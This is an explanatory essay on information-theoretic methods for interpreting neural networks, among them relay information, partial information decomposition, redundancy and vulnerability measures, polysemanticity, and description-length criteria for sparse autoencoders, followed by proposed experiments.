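In the composite network, the search found the right pair of neurons for each digit. In an ordinary network trained on all ten digits, the information about each digit was spread over many neurons, and the groups for different digits overlapped. Hintze and Adami then switched off groups of neurons by setting their activations to zero. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the resulting damage in the composite network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one.

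This check is important because 60,000 images are too few to sample all the possible codes, as with the wider binary layers discussed earlier. Hintze and Adami argue that the resulting errors are small because the digit holds only 3.32 bits, but the damage from switching neurons off doesn't depend on that argument.

Duplicated information is a bigger problem. If we put one neuron of the copying layer in $T_R$ and the other two in $T_0$, the relay information is zero, because $T_0$ already gives the answer. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their search can fail when groups of neurons duplicate each other, but they don't expect such duplication to be prominent in many networks. There is some reason to doubt that, because many relay neurons in their own ordinary network were individually dispensable, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy.

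### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Two neurons that each hold 1 bit about a picture may hold the same bit or different ones. Classical information theory has no notion of whether two pieces of information are the same, as *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) points out. Partial information decomposition tries to supply one. According to *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Williams and Beer first proposed it in 2010. For two neurons it divides the information about a label into four parts:

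$$I(T_1,T_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

The redundant part $R$ is available from either neuron. The unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each available from only one of them, and the synergistic part $S$ is available only from both together. Each neuron on its own therefore gives

$$I(T_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(T_2;Y)=R+U_2$$

If the label is the XOR of two neurons whose values are independent fair bits, neither neuron alone gives any information about it. Provided that no part is negative, $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must all be zero, and the whole bit of information about the label is synergistic. If both neurons are copies of the label, it follows from the same equations that the whole bit is redundant.

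The three equations usually don't determine all four unknowns. Suppose the label is 1 only when both bits are 1. Each bit alone then gives 0.31 bits about the label, and the two together give 0.81. Redundancy could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits, with synergy rising alongside it from 0.19 to 0.5. Researchers need an extra definition to choose a value, and they have proposed several that give different values.

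The number of parts also grows rapidly with the number of neurons, to 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. The theory itself may have a deeper problem, since *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites three recent papers that report inconsistency or impossibility results for such decompositions.

In large networks, researchers often consider only two components at a time. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes work that compared every pair of attention heads in the language model Gemma 3 4B. As the paper notes, this work found synergy only between pairs. A pairwise calculation on the parity layer above would find no information about the label, because no two of the layer's neurons together carry any.

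### Two averages that avoid the full decomposition

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found two summaries that come out the same whichever definition of redundancy one prefers. The degree of redundancy is the average number of neurons that can each supply a piece of information about the label on their own. The degree of vulnerability is the average number of neurons that a piece of information can't do without:

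$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(T_i;Y)}{I(T;Y)},\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(T_i;Y\,|\,T_{-i})}{I(T;Y)}$$

where $T_{-i}$ stands for all the neurons except $T_i$. A piece of information that three neurons each hold appears three times in the first sum, however we decide to measure the size of the piece. The number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The two averages distinguish all three layers in the earlier table. Redundancy and vulnerability are both 1 for the one-neuron layer, 0 and 3 for the parity layer, and 3 and 0 for the copying layer.

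Gutknecht and colleagues tracked these averages in a small MNIST classifier. They trained it ten times for 10,000 epochs, and it reached 95.5% test accuracy. Three of its five hidden layers had five neurons each, so those three could be compared directly. Every activation took one of eight levels, which made the information finite.

Redundancy about the digit rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. It then dipped and rose again in the two deeper layers, while in the earliest layer it settled at a lower level. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer and every run. So the digit could be read from more individual neurons, and less of the information depended on any particular one. Ehrlich and colleagues had earlier shown that, in the same kind of network, fewer neurons need to be read together as training proceeds, but they couldn't show whether the information ended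 up in one neuron or in many.

The researchers also removed neurons from the trained networks one at a time. A neuron's contribution to vulnerability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the resulting loss of accuracy. Within individual layers, the correlations were 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83. Simpler indicators, such as the size of a neuron's weights, mostly failed to predict the loss consistently.

In a further experiment, the researchers silenced one random neuron of a layer at every training step. This cut the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100 and hardly changed the network's accuracy. Removing a neuron from such a layer afterwards lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. This is good evidence that vulnerability measures something real about how a small network works, because they changed it deliberately and the network's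 response to damage changed as predicted.

Even so, low vulnerability doesn't guarantee that the network will work without a neuron. The remaining neurons may contain the same information in a form that the later layers, whose weights are fixed, can't use.

The measure also seems to become less informative in wide layers. In a convolutional autoencoder for pictures of faces, Gutknecht and colleagues treated up to 2,048 activations in a layer as separate neurons and used the input picture in place of the label. Vulnerability was about zero in every layer throughout training. With that many activations, removing one probably still leaves nearly every picture with its own code, so vulnerability would be about zero whatever the network had learned.

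Averages can also hide differences within a layer. Gutknecht and colleagues give an example with a two-bit label. One bit is the XOR of two neurons, and two other neurons each hold a copy of the other bit. The layer as a whole has a redundancy of 1 and a vulnerability of 1, the same as a layer in which a separate neuron holds each bit. They also stress that these averages describe how information is arranged and don't identify the mechanism that produced the arrangement.

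### Why neurons respond to several features

Neurons would be easier to interpret if each stood for one feature, such as a curve or a topic. But most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that we should expect this from an efficient code.

Suppose each feature is absent with probability $s$, and its value takes $h$ bits to specify when it is present. If a neuron can also hold $h$ bits, the best possible code needs

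$$1-s+\frac{1}{h}\left[s\log_2\frac1s+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1}{1-s}\right]$$

neurons per feature. With $s=0.9$ and $h=16$, this is about 0.13, so 100 features fit into 13 neurons. A code that reserves a neuron for each feature needs 100. The formula roughly matches how many dimensions per feature small networks used in a 2022 experiment by Elhage and colleagues, except where those networks settled on more robust but less efficient codes.

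Noise is another reason to spread features across neurons. Dropout, a common training method, silences a random fraction of the neurons in each layer. If it silences 20% in each of five layers, a dense code without redundancy keeps about 33% of its capacity. A code with error correction can keep 80%, but it has to represent each feature across several neurons.

Marshall and Kirchner also describe a task for which, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can reliably decode the optimal code. From this they conjecture that the more efficient a network's code is, the harder it is to interpret.

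They then tested whether weighted sums of neurons might be easier to explain than single neurons. For each layer of GPT-2 XL, a larger language model wrote an explanation of when a random weighted sum of all the layer's neurons was high or low, and another model tried to predict the sum on new text from the explanation alone. Explanations of single neurons worked relatively well in the first layers, worse up to about two thirds of the way through the network, and better again after that. Explanations of the random sums worked well in the layers where those of single neurons worked badly.

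If a random mixture is easier to explain than a neuron, then neurons probably aren't the right units to interpret in that layer, though random mixtures are unlikely to be either. The coding theory explains why features have to share neurons, but it doesn't identify the features.

### How much can each pixel change?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, look at the input instead of the neurons. They take one picture and add independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, making the noise as large as they can without moving the layer's activations more than a small distance:

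$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i\ln\sigma_i\quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2\le\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise on pixel $i$, $f(x)$ is the layer's original activation vector and $x'$ is the noisy picture. The entropy of the noise on a pixel is $\ln\sigma_i$ plus a constant, and they treat this entropy as the information about that pixel which the layer discards. For example, if a unit adds 3 times one pixel to 0.3 times another, the second pixel can take noise with ten times the standard deviation, so the unit discards $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats more about the second pixel than about the first.

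This differs from asking whether a decoder can reconstruct the pixel. A network that gives zero weight to one white pixel in the middle of a white wall discards that pixel entirely, yet a decoder could fill it in from its neighbours. A unit that adds up all the pixels uses every one of them, but a decoder can't recover any single pixel from the sum.

Ma and colleagues found that, among networks trained to recognise birds, deeper ones usually discarded more information, and more accurate ones tended to discard more from the background relative to the bird. They then checked whether the pixels about which a network discards the least information lie on the bird. In a VGG-16 network, their measure marked 58% of the pixels in the bird's bounding box as important, while the best other method they tried marked 51%.

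The measure applies to a single picture and a network with fixed weights, so it doesn't require a distribution over networks. The randomness comes from noise the researchers add, so the result depends on the size of the permitted distance $\epsilon$ and on the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures are far from independent. Comparing the bird with the background also assumes that the background is irrelevant to the task.

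The result is a map of the picture, which reveals more about what the layer represents than a single number for the whole layer does. If the map highlights a bird's head, we know which pixels affect the layer, but not whether it responds to the head's colour, its outline or the length of the beak.

### Judging features by the length of a description

Many researchers now search for features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out that this favours extremely wide dictionaries and propose choosing the dictionary that accurately describes the activations in the fewest bits.

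The two criteria differ because naming a feature takes more bits in a larger dictionary. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of 16,000 takes about 14. If we split every feature into 16 nearly identical versions, the number of active features stays the same, but the description gets 4 bits longer for each active feature. The split is worthwhile only if a more accurate reconstruction saves at least that many bits.

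In an example with MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that features for substantial line segments gave the shortest description. Features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments gave longer ones. People looking at handwriting would probably choose line segments too, so in this case the shortest description was also understandable.

We can't assume that a concise description of a network's activations shows what they mean. Judging by Marshall and Kirchner's argument, a compact code may be very hard to read, and a dictionary can describe activations concisely without matching the features that later layers use. To find out whether the dictionary's features match, researchers have to change one in the activations and see whether the network's answer changes accordingly.

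### Do two networks compute in the same way?

Researchers would also like to know whether two networks with different weights do the same thing internally. In a short research sprint, a small team tried to measure this with mutual information. They reasoned that if two networks pass through equivalent intermediate states, then a layer of one should determine the corresponding layer of the other. For layers $A$ and $B$ they calculated

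$$\frac{I(A;B)}{H(A,B)}$$

which is 1 when each layer determines the other and 0 when they are independent. To get a similarity score for two networks, they averaged this ratio over all pairs of layers.

They trained 20 networks to return the first of five input bits and another 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed answer for each of the 32 possible inputs. They expected the second group of networks to resemble one another more than the first group did, because the team thought a lookup table was almost the only way to do the second task. The plots were noisy, and the team could not tell whether they supported the theory.

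The team came to doubt the approach itself. They had used mutual information as a stand-in for "doing the same thing", but tested it with a prediction only loosely connected to that idea. They had chosen several settings arbitrarily, including how close two activation vectors had to be to count as equal. They also hadn't decided beforehand what each possible result would mean.

A network also doesn't get the highest score when compared with itself, a defect the team noticed. Suppose one layer keeps all 5 bits about the input and the next keeps only 1. The two comparisons of a layer with itself give 1, and the two comparisons between different layers give 0.2, so the network's similarity to itself is the average, 0.6.

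A more basic problem is that the ratio is 1 for any two layers that distinguish all 32 inputs. Two untrained networks can do this, and so can two networks trained on different tasks. Conversely, two people could solve a Rubik's cube by the same method but hardly ever have their cubes in the same state, if one starts with the white face and the other with the yellow.

### One network or many?

The team had first considered measuring the mutual information between two whole networks. But a network with fixed weights has no entropy, so they would have needed a distribution over networks, and they guessed that estimating one would take billions of training runs. Researchers disagree about whether studying a single trained network should require such a distribution.

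The case against averaging over networks is that a trained network is one particular algorithm, and we should be able to describe how it processes information without mentioning other networks. Averaging may even destroy what we want to study. Suppose neuron 7 in one layer switches on exactly when neuron 3 in the previous layer does. If we shuffle the neurons in each layer along with their weights, we get networks that give exactly the same answers but have other neurons in those two roles. If we average over all of these networks, knowing neuron 3's activity gives us almost no information about neuron 7's, although in the original network neuron 3 determines neuron 7's activity.

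If we keep the weights fixed, Shannon's measures depend only on which inputs a layer maps to the same output, so they often can't show that training has changed anything.

One reply is that the question is incomplete until we specify "mutual information of what, with what, given what". For example, an image generator turns random noise into a picture. Given the prompt and the weights, the noise determines the whole picture, so the mutual information between the noise and the picture is trivial. The mutual information between two patches of the picture is more interesting, because it depends on how the network coordinates them. If we fix only the training data and leave the weights unknown, we can ask how well a network's answer to one prompt predicts its answer to another.

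This reply removes much of the confusion, but it doesn't help with a layer of an ordinary classifier, where only the input is random and the information is again constant or infinite.

Another suggestion is to use a distribution over weights close to the trained ones:

$$p(w)\propto p_0(w)\,e^{-L_D(w)/\tau}$$

Here $p_0$ is a prior distribution over the weights, $L_D$ is the training loss, and we consider only the region around the trained network. The temperature $\tau$ determines how much extra loss we accept. Averaging over these weights blurs differences between activations that are small compared with the effect of small weight changes, as does the weight noise that Achille, Paolini and Soatto used to define effective information. The shuffled networks are mostly far away in weight space, so the averaging can preserve the connection between neurons 3 and 7.

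The temperature plays a similar role to bin width. A very low temperature leaves us with a single network and the original problem, while a very high one includes networks that work differently. Even at a moderate temperature, some nearby networks may lack the circuit we want to study. Proponents therefore suggest also requiring the networks to preserve it, but then we have to know what the circuit is before we measure it.

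### Experiments that could decide

The clearest test would use networks whose workings we already know. Researchers could build small networks by hand, or join specialised ones as Hintze and Adami did, and use nearby weights to measure the information between pairs of activations. They could then replace one activation in a pair with its value for a different input and record how much the other changes. If the information predicted these changes better than correlations or gradients do over a wide range of temperatures, that would support using nearby weights. The support would be weak if the method worked only at a temperature chosen after seeing the results.

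The same experiment could show that the distribution is unnecessary. If a measure that keeps the weights fixed predicts the effects equally well, we can study a single network without considering its neighbours. The results on vulnerability already suggest this for layers of five neurons with eight activation levels. The question is still open for wide layers with continuous activations.

Retraining would test the broader average, which treats the weights as unknown. A measure based on this average should predict which relationships reappear when we train new networks on the same data. If a relationship controls one network's answers but rarely reappears in others, averaging over training runs is the wrong way to explain that network, though it may still be useful for studying the training method.

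None of these experiments tests whether a measure can find meaning that nobody has already proposed. To test this, researchers could train two networks on digits whose colour and shape both determine the label, training one to rely on colour and the other on shape. On the training pictures, a layer in each network could have 1 bit of information about each of label, colour and shape. On new pictures in which colour and shape vary independently, the first network's layer would ideally have 1 bit about colour and none about shape, and the second's would have the reverse.

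Mutual information would separate the two networks in this test only because somebody had thought to measure colour and shape. A stronger test would give a method only the activations and check whether it finds the difference, for example by searching for the features with the shortest description. If it succeeded on many pairs of networks whose differences the experimenters had hidden from it, we'd have good evidence that amounts of information can help us discover what a layer represents.
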